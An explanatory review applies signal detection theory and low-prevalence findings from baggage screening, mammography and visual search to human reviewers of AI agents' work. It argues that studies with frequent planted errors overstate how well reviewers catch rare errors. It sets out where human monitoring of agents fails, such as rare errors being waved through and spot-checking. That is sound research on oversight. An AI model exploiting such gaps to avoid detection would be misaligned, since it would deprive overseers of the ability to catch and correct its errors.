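# Rare errors and missed errors: low-prevalence effects and signal detection analysis in studies of AI agent oversight

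## Reviewing an agent's work as a detection task

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as opening web pages, editing files, running code or sending messages, and chooses each step based on the last. Agents make mistakes, and the common safeguard is a person who checks the work. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026, *Keeping an Eye on AI*). Human review only helps if the reviewer catches errors, but research on visual search and airport screening finds that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, mainly because they become more willing to answer that no target is present. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Agents' errors become rarer as agents improve. If the effect carries over to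 people who review agents, they would miss a larger share of the errors that remain, and experiments that put errors in half the items would overstate how well reviewers do at work. Few studies have tested this directly.

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to share a confidential budget file with four named colleagues. The agent enters four addresses, shares the file and writes a short note saying the job is done. The manager reads the note, perhaps scrolls through a few screenshots, and either accepts the work or flags it as wrong. If the agent chose someone with the same name at another company from the autocomplete list, a stranger now has the budget, and the only visible sign is one line in one screenshot.

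The example is invented, but this type of error is real. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark of long computer-use tasks, gives the example of checking whether a sensitive file went to the intended recipients. It also lists ways a run can end normally and still be wrong: the agent used the wrong input, overlooked a constraint in the instruction, or did something nobody had asked for. In a first study with 12 users, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that the record of an agent's actions was long and tiresome to check, and that participants missed small errors that had large effects.

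### Four outcomes

The manager can do two things, and the work can be in two states, which makes four outcomes.

| | Reviewer flags the item | Reviewer accepts the item |
|---|---|---|
| The item contains an error | Hit | Miss |
| The item is sound | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The hit rate, H, is the share of flawed items that the reviewer flags, and the miss rate is 1 − H. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags; the other sound items are correct acceptances. Prevalence, p, is the share of all reviewed items that contain an error. H and F are each calculated from a single row of the table, so making errors rarer does not by itself change either rate. If H falls when errors become rare, something about the reviewer or the errors has changed.

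Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied this scheme to the oversight of AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, published in *Minds and Machines*. They argue that oversight cannot be effective unless people reliably detect errors, which include unfair as well as inaccurate outputs, and they propose using signal detection theory to study whether people do. The theory separates sensitivity, how well a person can detect errors, from response bias, how inclined they are to report an error given the evidence they perceive. Features of the task, the system and the person may affect either one. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two later online experiments that used signal detection theory to analyse how people checked information an AI system had extracted.

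Langer et al. add that the truth settles which row of the table an inaccurate output belongs in, but someone must choose a standard of fairness before an unfair output can be classified. Agent work often resembles the unfair case. If the agent also renamed the budget file to match the others in its folder, whether that is an error depends on how one reads the manager's instruction. Until someone decides, the item can't be assigned to a row and the rates are meaningless.

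The scheme covers only whether a reviewer notices an error. Gaube and her colleagues place error detection second among three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight, above taking over from a system that has failed and below a partnership that outperforms both the human and the machine. A reviewer who notices an error must also be able to act on it, so *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists causal power over the system alongside adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions.

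### Sensitivity and criterion

The standard version of signal detection theory uses a single number to represent how suspicious each item looks to the reviewer. Most sound items look clean, but a few look odd for harmless reasons. Flawed items also vary, but they look more suspicious on average. The model represents the two groups as overlapping bell curves (normal distributions) of equal width, which is why it is called "equal-variance". The reviewer flags every item above some threshold of suspicion. The hit rate is the share of flawed items above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items above it. Because the curves overlap, no threshold eliminates both misses and false alarms. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

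Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the line relative to the midpoint between the centres. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which uses the same model to study when language models choose to act, gives the formulas that recover both from the two rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

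c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. With an error as the signal, a positive c means that the reviewer wants more evidence than the midpoint before flagging, and so leans toward "fine". A negative c means a lean toward flagging. (At rates of exactly 0 or 1 the function z is infinite, so researchers with small samples apply a correction first.)

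A reviewer who flags 84% of flawed items and 16% of sound ones has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2 and a c of about 0. A second reviewer flags 50% of flawed items and 2.3% of sound ones. Since z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.023) is about −2, d′ is again about 2, but c is about 1. The two reviewers tell flawed work from sound work equally well, but the second misses half of all errors while the first misses about one in six, because the second's threshold for flagging an item is one standard deviation higher.

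The second reviewer is no worse than the first at telling errors from correct work, so teaching them what errors look like would not address the difference between the two. An employer could instead persuade the second reviewer to flag on weaker evidence, which would raise their hit rate to 84% but also raise their false-alarm rate from 2.3% to 16%.

Studies differ in which event they count as the signal, so readers need to check this before comparing results. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct AI advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm, whereas an error-detection study would count accepting incorrect advice as a miss. Switching conventions leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a reviewer who tends to accept the AI's work has a positive c in an error-detection study and a negative c in *Beyond AI advice*.

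### Where the line should be

A reviewer who wants to keep total losses down should flag an item when accepting it would cost more, on average, than flagging it. The expected cost of accepting is the probability that the item is flawed times the cost of a miss. The expected cost of flagging is the probability that it is sound times the cost of a false alarm. Rearranged with Bayes' rule, the comparison becomes a rule about the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the reviewer's impression would be if the item were flawed than if it were sound. The reviewer should flag when this ratio exceeds

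β = [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, give the formula in a slightly more general form, in which each cost is the difference in value between the right response and the wrong one. For two bell curves of equal width, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio grows in a straight line with suspicion, at a slope of d′, so the ideal position of the line is

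c = ln β / d′

When half the items are flawed and the two kinds of mistake are equally serious, the ideal β is 1 and the ideal c is 0, which is the first reviewer's criterion. If prevalence drops to 2% and nothing else changes, the ideal β becomes 0.98/0.02, or 49. The natural logarithm of 49 is about 3.9, so with a d′ of 2 the ideal c is about 1.95. A reviewer using that criterion flags fewer than 0.2% of sound items and only about 17% of flawed ones. This reviewer has lost no ability and may be working as hard as ever. Missing 83% of errors can be rational here, because at those odds a moderately suspicious item is still far more likely to be sound.

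The bias toward approving work grows when errors are hard to see. At a d′ of 1, the same β of 49 puts the ideal c near 3.9, and a reviewer using that criterion would flag fewer than one in a thousand flawed items. Under this model, when errors are both rare and subtle, a reviewer who weighs misses and false alarms equally does best by approving almost everything.

Misses and false alarms are seldom equally harmful, though. A false alarm takes the office manager a few minutes to check in the sharing settings, while a miss gives a stranger access to the budget. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues for human oversight partly because agents' wrong actions can be costly or irreversible. When misses are much more harmful than false alarms, the best position for the line moves back down. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who sees 1,000 items, of which 20 are flawed, the formula gives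 the following.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Ideal c | Errors caught, of 20 | Sound items flagged, of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.95 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 times | 0.79 | 12 | 36 |
| 49 times | 0 | 17 | 157 |
| 100 times | −0.36 | 18 | 255 |

If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, this exactly offsets a prevalence of 2%, and the ideal reviewer behaves as if half the items were flawed and both errors were equally bad. So a drop in the hit rate at low prevalence does not by itself show that a reviewer is failing. One also has to know whether the reviewer's threshold for flagging an item has moved further than the relative harm of the two errors justifies.

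Two things make this ideal hard to reach in practice. Douer and Meyer's calculation assumes an operator who fully knows the automated system's characteristics, whereas nobody tells the office manager what share of the agent's tasks go wrong. They also point out that designers and operators may value the same outcomes differently. Each false alarm takes up the reviewer's own time, while a miss may harm a customer, or a colleague some months later. The reviewer can therefore set a threshold for flagging errors that is sensible for them but much too high for the organisation.

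### What accuracy hides

Accuracy, the share of all judgments that are right, is the most familiar score but a poor one for this purpose. At a prevalence of 2%, a reviewer who accepts everything unread is right 98% of the time. The first reviewer, who catches 84% of errors and clears 84% of sound items, is right 84% of the time at any prevalence, and so appears to do much worse than no review. Even the ideal reviewer, if misses and false alarms count as equally bad, is right 98.2% of the time, only 0.2 percentage points more than the reviewer who reads nothing.

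Accuracy also combines the two quantities that the theory separates. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) criticize research on AI judges for this in *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of AI models as reviewers of other models' work. They argue that a score can change because the judge has become better at telling good work from bad or because it has become more inclined to call work bad, and that the two changes call for opposite responses.

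Accuracy can also hide a change in people's response bias. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to decide whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, while others saw a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation declared a theme present on weaker evidence, with a c between 0.19 and 0.34 lower than that of people working alone. The study supports the use of signal detection analysis, but because participants were looking for themes in word sets rather than errors in an agent's work, it provides little evidence about the direction of bias in people reviewing agents.

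Prevalence distorts another number that matters to whoever follows up the flags: the share of flags that are real errors. (Statisticians call it positive predictive value, and machine-learning researchers call it precision.) It equals

pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

For the first reviewer at 50% prevalence, the share of flags that are correct is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.08), or 84%. At 2% prevalence, 1,000 items contain 20 flawed ones, of which the reviewer flags about 17, and 980 sound ones, of which the reviewer flags about 157. Only 17 of the 174 flags are correct, about 10%, even though the reviewer's sensitivity and criterion have not changed. A team that saw five correct flags out of six in a trial at 50% prevalence will now find that nine out of ten are false alarms, and someone will very likely ask the reviewer to flag less.

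This is also the simplest reason not to apply results from an experiment with frequent errors to a workplace with rare ones. Accuracy and the share of flags that mark real errors change with prevalence even if the reviewer's behavior does not. The formulas above can correct for this using H and F from the experiment, but the correction is valid only if H and F stay the same when errors become rare, and the low-prevalence effect is the claim that H falls.

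### Where agent review strains the model

The model assumes that every item is either flawed or sound, that the reviewer's evidence about each item can be reduced to a single number, that this number is normally distributed with equal variance for flawed and sound items, and that the reviewer's criterion stays fixed across the trials being counted. It was built for brief, uniform trials, and reviewing an agent's work is rarely like that. The mismatch matters because some violations of these assumptions can be mistaken for a change in d′ or c.

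Equal width is the least likely assumption to hold. Agents' errors range from a crashed program to one wrong digit in a table, so flawed items probably vary more than sound ones in how suspicious they look. For example, the flawed curve might be 1.5 times as wide as the sound one, with its centre two of the sound curve's standard deviations higher. A reviewer with the line halfway between the centres would then have a hit rate of about 75% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, and the standard formula would give a d′ of about 1.7. If the same reviewer moved the line up to the centre of the flawed curve, the rates would be 50% and 2.3%, and the formula would give 2.0. A study that compares high and low prevalence using a single pair of rates for each could therefore report a change in reviewers' ability when only the line has moved.

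Items can also be long. AgentHorizon describes checks that may require details scattered across hundreds of screenshots and action logs. Prevalence then depends on whether an item is a single step or a whole task. If each step has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 10% of ten-step tasks contain an error, and about 40% of fifty-step tasks do. Errors by the same agent are therefore rare for a reviewer who approves each step but common for one who approves whole tasks. Ten steps is a realistic length, since *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before intervention. False alarms accumulate in the same way. A reviewer who wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps will raise at least one objection in about 40% of error-free fifty-step tasks.

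Many reviewers do not examine the whole item. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which seventeen developers described their oversight as spot-checking and rules of thumb, not full review. A reviewer who never opened the screenshot with the wrong address had no evidence to weigh, so their decision criterion did not affect the outcome.

A long item can also contain several errors, but the four-way table records only one outcome per item. A reviewer who finds a misspelt file name, flags the task and stops has scored a hit, even if they missed a wrong recipient and that error survives the correction. A reviewer can also score a hit by flagging a flawed item for an unrelated reason. Chen and colleagues guard against this in their experiment by recording whether the AI reviewer named the requirement that the work had violated, which it did in 98% of its catches.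 Studies of human reviewers need the same check, because otherwise a generally suspicious reviewer gets credit for errors they never saw.

A reviewer's threshold for calling something an error may also shift over time. People learn from what they see an agent do, and one conspicuous failure may make them check the next few tasks more closely. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a laboratory study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, followed participants through repeated interactions to see how their oversight changed and whether a visible failure made them re-engage. Rates averaged over a whole session can hide such changes.

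The model's most serious difficulty is with reviewers who can run tests, because it assumes that reviewers judge only the evidence they are given. A code reviewer can gather more, for example by running the program on an awkward input, and decides how much to gather. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, summarising what appears to be the same 36-person study, attributes participants' misplaced confidence to their choice of generic checks, which could not have exposed the silent defects.

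In a signal detection analysis, a reviewer's checking effort, meaning the time and tests they spend before deciding, can be mistaken for their criterion. A programmer might have a decisive test but run it on only half of the agent's tasks and accept the other half unread. They would catch 50% of errors and, allowing for an occasional slip, wrongly flag 1% of sound tasks. These rates give a d′ of 2.3 and a c of 1.2, the profile of a capable reviewer who demands strong evidence before flagging an error. But this programmer would flag anything that failed the test, and had no sensitivity on the half they didn't read. Asking them to be more suspicious would achieve little unless it led them to run the test more often.

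## Missed rare targets in visual search and airport screening

Most of the evidence that hit rates fall when targets are rare comes from visual search, the task of finding a target among other objects. Laboratory experiments usually show a target on half the trials or on all of them, but a radiologist reading screening mammograms in North America can expect three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to the review *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016). Wolfe is a psychologist whose laboratory did much of the work on rare targets.

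### The simulated baggage task

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, used a task that resembled baggage screening but needed no training. Each display showed overlapping, semi-transparent grey photographs of objects on a noisy background, and observers had to say whether one of the objects was a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). Wolfe's review gives the lower prevalence as 2%. False alarms fell as misses rose, as one would expect if observers had raised their criterion.

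Experiments like this need many trials, because even 2,000 displays at 1% prevalence contain only 20 target tools. Researchers therefore mostly test students and other volunteers, and have far fewer results from professionals.

Wolfe and his colleagues suggested that observers who repeatedly and correctly answer "nothing there" end each search a little sooner, until they stop before they would typically have found a target. Consistent with this, observers answered faster on the trials leading up to a miss than on those leading up to a hit.

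### Slips of a habitual key press

Fleck and Mitroff thought that many of these observers had seen the tool. After dozens of "nothing there" responses in a row, observers may have pressed the usual key before they could stop themselves. If so, low prevalence causes response errors, and observers would correct most of them if given the chance.

Twenty young adults searched for tools in displays of 3 to 18 non-overlapping objects. Each person did 200 trials at 50% prevalence, 200 at 10% and 1,000 at 2%. Half the participants could press an extra key to reverse their previous answer. The table shows the results, with d′ and c calculated from the group's average rates using the formulas given earlier.

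| Prevalence | Missed, no correction allowed | False alarms, no correction allowed | d′ | c | Missed by the other group, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 | 10% |

In the group that could not correct its answers, misses tripled while d′ stayed the same. These values are approximate because they come from averages over ten people. At a d′ of 3.7 and a prevalence of 2%, the ideal c would be about 1.0 if misses and false alarms were equally bad. The observers' c was 1.4, even though the experimenters had told them to treat the task like airport security, where no dangerous item may get through. So they were more reluctant to report a tool than the low prevalence justified, although they had also been somewhat reluctant at 50% prevalence.

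Before corrections, the group that could correct its answers had almost the same problem, with miss rates of 8%, 19% and 27%. At 2% prevalence, corrections lowered the miss rate from 27% to 10%, so these observers noticed well over half of their misses almost at once. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence does not affect the error rate in correctable search.

That conclusion is stronger than their data support. Misses still rose from 4% to 10% when targets were rare, even after corrections. The difference was not statistically significant, but the group had only ten people, who each saw only 20 tools in the low-prevalence block. The task was also easy and fast, with average responses under three seconds, so one would expect slips of the finger. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 that observers still frequently miss some types of rare target when they can correct themselves.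 The habit of pressing one key may explain many of the misses in simple searches, but a shift in the criterion seems to matter more in harder ones.

Fleck and Mitroff describe a further test of the objection, a then-forthcoming experiment in which Wolfe's group gave observers "speeding tickets" for answering too fast. Observers slowed down, but their miss rates stayed fairly high. Fleck and Mitroff answered that observers might have waited before starting to search, or that the delay might have been too short to overcome the habit.

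How far this applies to agent review depends on how the reviewer responds. Someone who approves an agent's steps by pressing the same key every few seconds is in much the same position as Fleck and Mitroff's observers, and an undo button would probably help. It would not help if the agent's action can no longer be reversed, as when it has shared a budget file with a stranger who has already opened it.

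### Radiologists and newly trained screeners

Radiologists are a good test of the key-press explanation because they work slowly. Fleck and Mitroff report that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 images a day, so a hasty key press is unlikely to explain a miss. They therefore doubted that prevalence caused radiologists' errors, and cited a 2003 laboratory study by Gur and colleagues that found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy.

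Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal caseload of an urban hospital's breast-screening service. The radiologists had agreed to this, and the cases were added slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Later, six radiologists read all 100 cases in a session where half the images showed cancer. The trade report *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* gives the miss rates for the same cancers as 30% in the clinic and 12% in the session. False alarms were somewhat less common in the clinic.

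This is probably the most useful comparison in the literature for applying the effect to real work, because the observers were experts, the images were the same and the low prevalence was real. But prevalence wasn't the only difference. In the session the radiologists knew they were reading for a study, had no patients waiting and did not have to recall a healthy woman for more tests if they raised a false alarm. Any of these might have made them readier to report a cancer. Wolfe suggests that low prevalence may account for about half of the errors in breast screening. That estimate assumes that prevalence explains the whole gap between 30% and 12%. The inserted cancers were also fairly subtle.

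Airport screeners have training that laboratory volunteers lack, and they see very few real threats. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, compared newly trained officers at high and low prevalence and found that, like volunteers, they missed more targets when targets were rare. Wolfe's review reports a similar result for cytologists, who read cervical smears. Training and professional responsibility evidently do not remove the effect, although results from new screeners are limited evidence about people with ten years in the job.

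### Two thresholds

An observer can miss a target by looking at it and judging it harmless, or by giving up before reaching it. The single criterion of standard signal detection theory does not distinguish these two kinds of miss. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) proposed a model that separates them.

In their model, the observer attends to one object after another and weighs how much each looks like a target. If the evidence for an object exceeds a decision criterion, the observer answers "target present" and the trial ends. Otherwise, the observer moves on to another object. If the search lasts longer than a quitting threshold, the observer stops and answers "nothing there". When targets become rare, observers raise the decision criterion and lower the quitting threshold.

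One can write the hit rate as a product:

H = q × h

Here q is the probability that the observer reaches the target before quitting, and h is the probability that the observer recognises the target after reaching it. (This leaves out lucky hits, where the observer mistakes some other object for the target.) Suppose that at high prevalence q is 0.98 and h is 0.95, which gives a hit rate of 93%. If rarity lowers q to 0.85 and h to 0.82, the hit rate drops to 70%. These invented values give the same miss rates as the 2005 experiment, 7% and 30%, without either threshold moving very far. Other pairs of values would fit equally well, so we cannot tell from miss rates alone which threshold is responsible.

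In one experiment, Wolfe and Van Wert gradually lowered prevalence from 100% to zero over 500 trials, then raised it again over the next 500. The observers' criterion and the time they took to answer "nothing there" changed with prevalence but lagged behind it, as one would expect if people estimate prevalence from what they have seen recently. Sensitivity and the time people took to report a target did not vary with prevalence.

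When Wolfe and Van Wert put targets on 98% of trials, people reported them about as quickly as before but took far longer to say that nothing was there. If prevalence only shifted a single preference between the two answers, "target present" responses should have become very fast, just as "nothing there" responses do when targets are rare. Instead, people kept looking for the target they expected, which suggests that they had one threshold for choosing between the answers and another for when to stop searching.

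Eye tracking shows the early stopping more directly. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019), a review of eye-movement research on baggage screening, reports that searchers fixate fewer objects as prevalence falls. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* reports a related experiment that kept prevalence the same but changed how soon people found targets. The experiment used an eye tracker to insert a target into the display partway through a search. When targets turned up sooner, people looked at fewer objects and gave up sooner on displays without a target, by more than three seconds in one condition. People seem to adjust how long they search to their recent experience, and prevalence is one part of that experience.

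But people can look at a target and still miss it. Radiology researchers have long sorted missed targets into those the reader never fixates, those the reader fixates for less than about half a second, and those the reader examines at length but dismisses. According to Wolfe's review, researchers have traditionally found the three kinds in roughly equal numbers. Slower reading would help most with targets the reader never fixated, and would help little with those the reader examined and dismissed.

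### How large the shift is across studies

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, carried out the largest meta-analysis of this research so far, combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The tasks ranged from finding a letter T among Ls to searching medical images and simulated baggage. Each comparison was between a low-prevalence condition, with targets on 1–30% of trials, and a medium-prevalence condition, with targets on 40–60%. They measured the change in c and d′ as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. They subtracted the low-prevalence value from the medium one, so a negative g for the criterion, c, means observers were more inclined to answer "nothing there" when targets were rare.

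| | Average g | 95% confidence interval | Range expected for a new study (95% prediction interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion (c) | −1.80 | −2.14 to −1.46 | −3.50 to −0.10 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 | −0.66 to 0.92 |

The criterion shift was very large by the standards of psychology. The change in sensitivity was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), though the interval does not rule out a modest loss when targets are rare. Todd Horowitz's 2017 meta-analysis of 37 effects from 13 publications also concluded that prevalence affects the criterion and not sensitivity.

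The Hedges' g of 1.80 can't be used directly as a shift in the criterion c, because the two are in different units. The criterion is measured in standard deviations of the evidence one observer sees, whereas g is measured in standard deviations of c across observers. Converting g to a shift in c therefore requires knowing how much c varies among observers. If its standard deviation is 0.3, a g of 1.80 is a shift of 0.54, and a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who started at a c of 0 would go from catching 84% of errors to catching 68%. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the shift would be 0.9 and the hit rate would drop to 54%. Using 1.80 itself as the shift would give a hit rate of 21%, which the meta-analysis does not support.

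The small change in d′ also helps to show which of the two thresholds causes more of the misses. Suppose an observer checks all 12 objects in a display, recognises a target 95% of the time and mistakes each harmless object for a target one time in 1,000. This gives a d′ of 3.9 and a c of 0.3. If the same observer checks only six objects, chosen at random, c rises to 1.3, but d′ also drops to 2.4, because the observer never looks at half of the targets. A lot of early quitting should therefore reduce sensitivity. Since Caruso and colleagues find no reliable loss, the stricter decision criterion probably causes more of the misses in these tasks than early quitting does. This inference is rough, because real searchers look at the most likely objects first and so lose less by stopping early. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) reaches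 a compatible conclusion for dynamic displays, where it attributes the effect to how much evidence an item needs before the observer responds to it.

Caruso and colleagues also examined which features of the studies affected the size of the criterion shift. The shift was almost one standard deviation larger when experimenters gave feedback after every trial than when they gave none (b = −0.97, 95% CI −1.86 to −0.08, p = 0.034). They explain that observers learn targets are rare each time feedback confirms that a target is absent. Feedback at the end of a block of trials made no reliable difference, but all six estimates for it came from a single publication.

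The shift also grew with the gap in prevalence, by 0.054 standard deviations for each additional percentage point between the two conditions (p = 0.015). A comparison of 50% with 2% would therefore show a shift about 1.2 standard deviations larger than a comparison of 50% with 25%. On this evidence, there is no threshold below which targets begin to count as rare.

Both results need some caution because Caruso and colleagues ran 24 regressions, 12 on the criterion and 12 on sensitivity, and about one in 20 would reach significance by chance. They found no significant difference by type of image or time limit, or between novices and professionals. Horowitz had found smaller shifts for simulated baggage and larger ones for simple shapes. The newer analysis did not confirm this, but it had too few studies of shapes to test them reliably.

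The average shift of −1.80 may be too large. When researchers plot each study's result against its precision, small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average. Here the smaller studies reported more extreme shifts (p = 0.013 in a standard test for asymmetry), which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think it more likely that the studies really differed from each other, and they note that the whole prediction interval lies below zero. That is good support for the direction of the effect, but much weaker support for its size. They also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects because the original publications had not reported enough data. The end of the prediction interval closest to zero is −0.10, a shift that hardly anyone would notice in practice.

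### Extremely rare targets

In most of the low-prevalence conditions in the meta-analysis, targets appeared on 2% to 5% of trials. Many real threats are much rarer, and so are some agent errors. Studying such rare targets takes a very large number of trials. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) used trials from people playing an airport-screening game on their phones.

The game had 78 illegal items, and 30 of them appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Detection followed the logarithm of an item's frequency (adjusted R² = 0.92), so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points. The straight-line relationship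 in the meta-analysis would not have predicted this pattern, because going from 2% to 0.1% would add only about 0.1 standard deviations to the criterion shift. Laboratory results at 2% may therefore be a poor guide to what happens at one in 1,000.

The game was slightly different, though, because it varied how often each item appeared, and an item can be rare even when illegal items overall are common. Mitroff makes the same point about mammography, where perhaps one examination in 100 or 200 shows a cancer but any particular sign of cancer may be ten times rarer. Similarly, if an agent often leaves a test failing but sends a file to the wrong person only once in a thousand tasks, its reviewer would see many errors but have almost no experience with the worst one.

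Players also had fewer chances to learn what the rarest items looked like, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the drop from 92% to 27%. That would be a loss of sensitivity, which hit rates for individual items can't separate from a higher criterion.

### Covert tests at airports

Discussions of rare targets often mention how often airport screeners miss prohibited items that testers try to get past them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) cites a miss rate for baggage screeners as high as 95%. Compared with the laboratory findings, this can look like an extreme case of the low-prevalence effect.

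Untrained observers in laboratory studies miss 30% to 40% of rare targets, or somewhat more, so a prevalence effect of that size would leave most of a 95% miss rate unexplained. Mitroff and Biggs's players missed 73% of the rarest items, but they were amateurs, and unfamiliarity may have caused some of those misses.

Screeners also face difficulties that would remain even if half of all bags held a weapon. Donnelly and colleagues report that objects in X-ray images overlap and show through one another, and that detection falls substantially as overlap increases. Screeners must look for guns, knives and explosives at once, and these appear in different colours on the screen. People who search for two colours at once spend much of their time looking at objects that could not be either target. Screeners often spend only about six seconds on an image while passengers queue. A tester may also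 have packed the item so that it is hard to recognise, which would lower sensitivity at any prevalence.

A covert test measures all of this together and has no high-prevalence condition for comparison. To find out how much prevalence contributes, researchers would have to give the same screeners the same bags again in a session where threats were common, as Evans and her colleagues did with mammograms.

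## The case that studies with frequent planted errors overstate detection

Errors may be far more common in experiments on people who oversee AI agents than in real work, just as targets are far more common in laboratory searches than in mammography. The argument that they are, and that the experiments therefore overstate how well reviewers detect errors, has three premises.

1. Studies of oversight put errors in a large share of the items that participants review.
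2. When people use agents for real work, a smaller share of the items they review contains an error.
3. As errors become rarer, reviewers lean further toward "fine" and so flag a smaller share of the flawed items.

If all three hold, the hit rate in such a study is higher than the same reviewers would achieve on the same errors at work. The conclusion is limited to the same reviewers and the same errors because a study can also differ from work in who reviews and how hard the errors are to see, and either difference could outweigh the effect of prevalence.

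### Who has argued it

Writers on AI oversight have mostly made parts of this argument rather than the whole. The third premise has the most support, nearly all of it from studies of tasks other than agent review. Besides the work on baggage and X-rays, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, report that people often miss rare road hazards. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) finds the same effect among people who label data for AI systems.

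Others start from the second premise and use incentives to argue for something like the third. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, which begins with the observation that AI tools fail rarely but unpredictably. A reviewer spends effort on output that is almost always right, so an employer has to pay more for the same vigilance as the tool improves. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives a related result: a worker who believes the error rate is lower will check for less time or the same time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that people lose the ability to engage with a system that seldom needs them. Willison (2025) relays a similar warning that organisations drop human oversight because things went well last time, and American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports the worry that bored bank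 employees will miss AI mistakes. Most of these writers have in mind reduced checking effort rather than a more conservative criterion, but either would lower the hit rate.

On the first premise, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes empirical work on oversight for consisting largely of controlled studies of artificial verification tasks. This criticism is about realism in general, of which error rates are only one part.

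In *Waved Through*, a personal commentary, Voss applies Wolfe's 2005 result to people who check AI output and concludes that nobody checks a tool that is right often enough, but does not ask what this means for oversight experiments. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) uses the idea to form a hypothesis about whether language models themselves notice rare failures, with no human overseer involved.

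The conclusion matters to anyone who uses a measured hit rate to plan staffing or safety. *READY or Not* (2026) presents a method for deciding whether a company can deploy an agent, in which the success rate of human review is either measured or stated openly as an assumption. A company that takes this rate from an experiment with frequent errors is assuming that the prevalence of errors doesn't affect it.

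### Carrying a hit rate from 50% to 2%

Suppose a study puts errors in half its items, and participants flag 84% of the flawed items and 16% of the sound ones. Their d′ is about 2 and their c about 0. To find what the same people would catch at another criterion, one runs the earlier formulas backwards:

H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ, the inverse of z, converts a number of standard deviations back into a proportion. At a prevalence of 2%, if misses and false alarms are equally bad, the ideal criterion is about 1.95. The table compares three reviewers on 1,000 items, 20 of them flawed. One keeps the old criterion, one moves halfway to the new ideal, and one moves all the way.

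| Criterion at 2% prevalence | c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors caught, of 20 | Sound items flagged, of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the study | 0 | 84% | 16% | 17 | 157 |
| Half the ideal shift | 0.97 | 51% | 2.4% | 10 | 24 |
| Full ideal shift | 1.95 | 17% | 0.2% | 3 | 2 |

An employer who took the study at face value would expect reviewers to miss 3 errors in every 1,000 items. They would miss 10 with half the shift and 17 with the full shift, which is barely better than having no reviewer.

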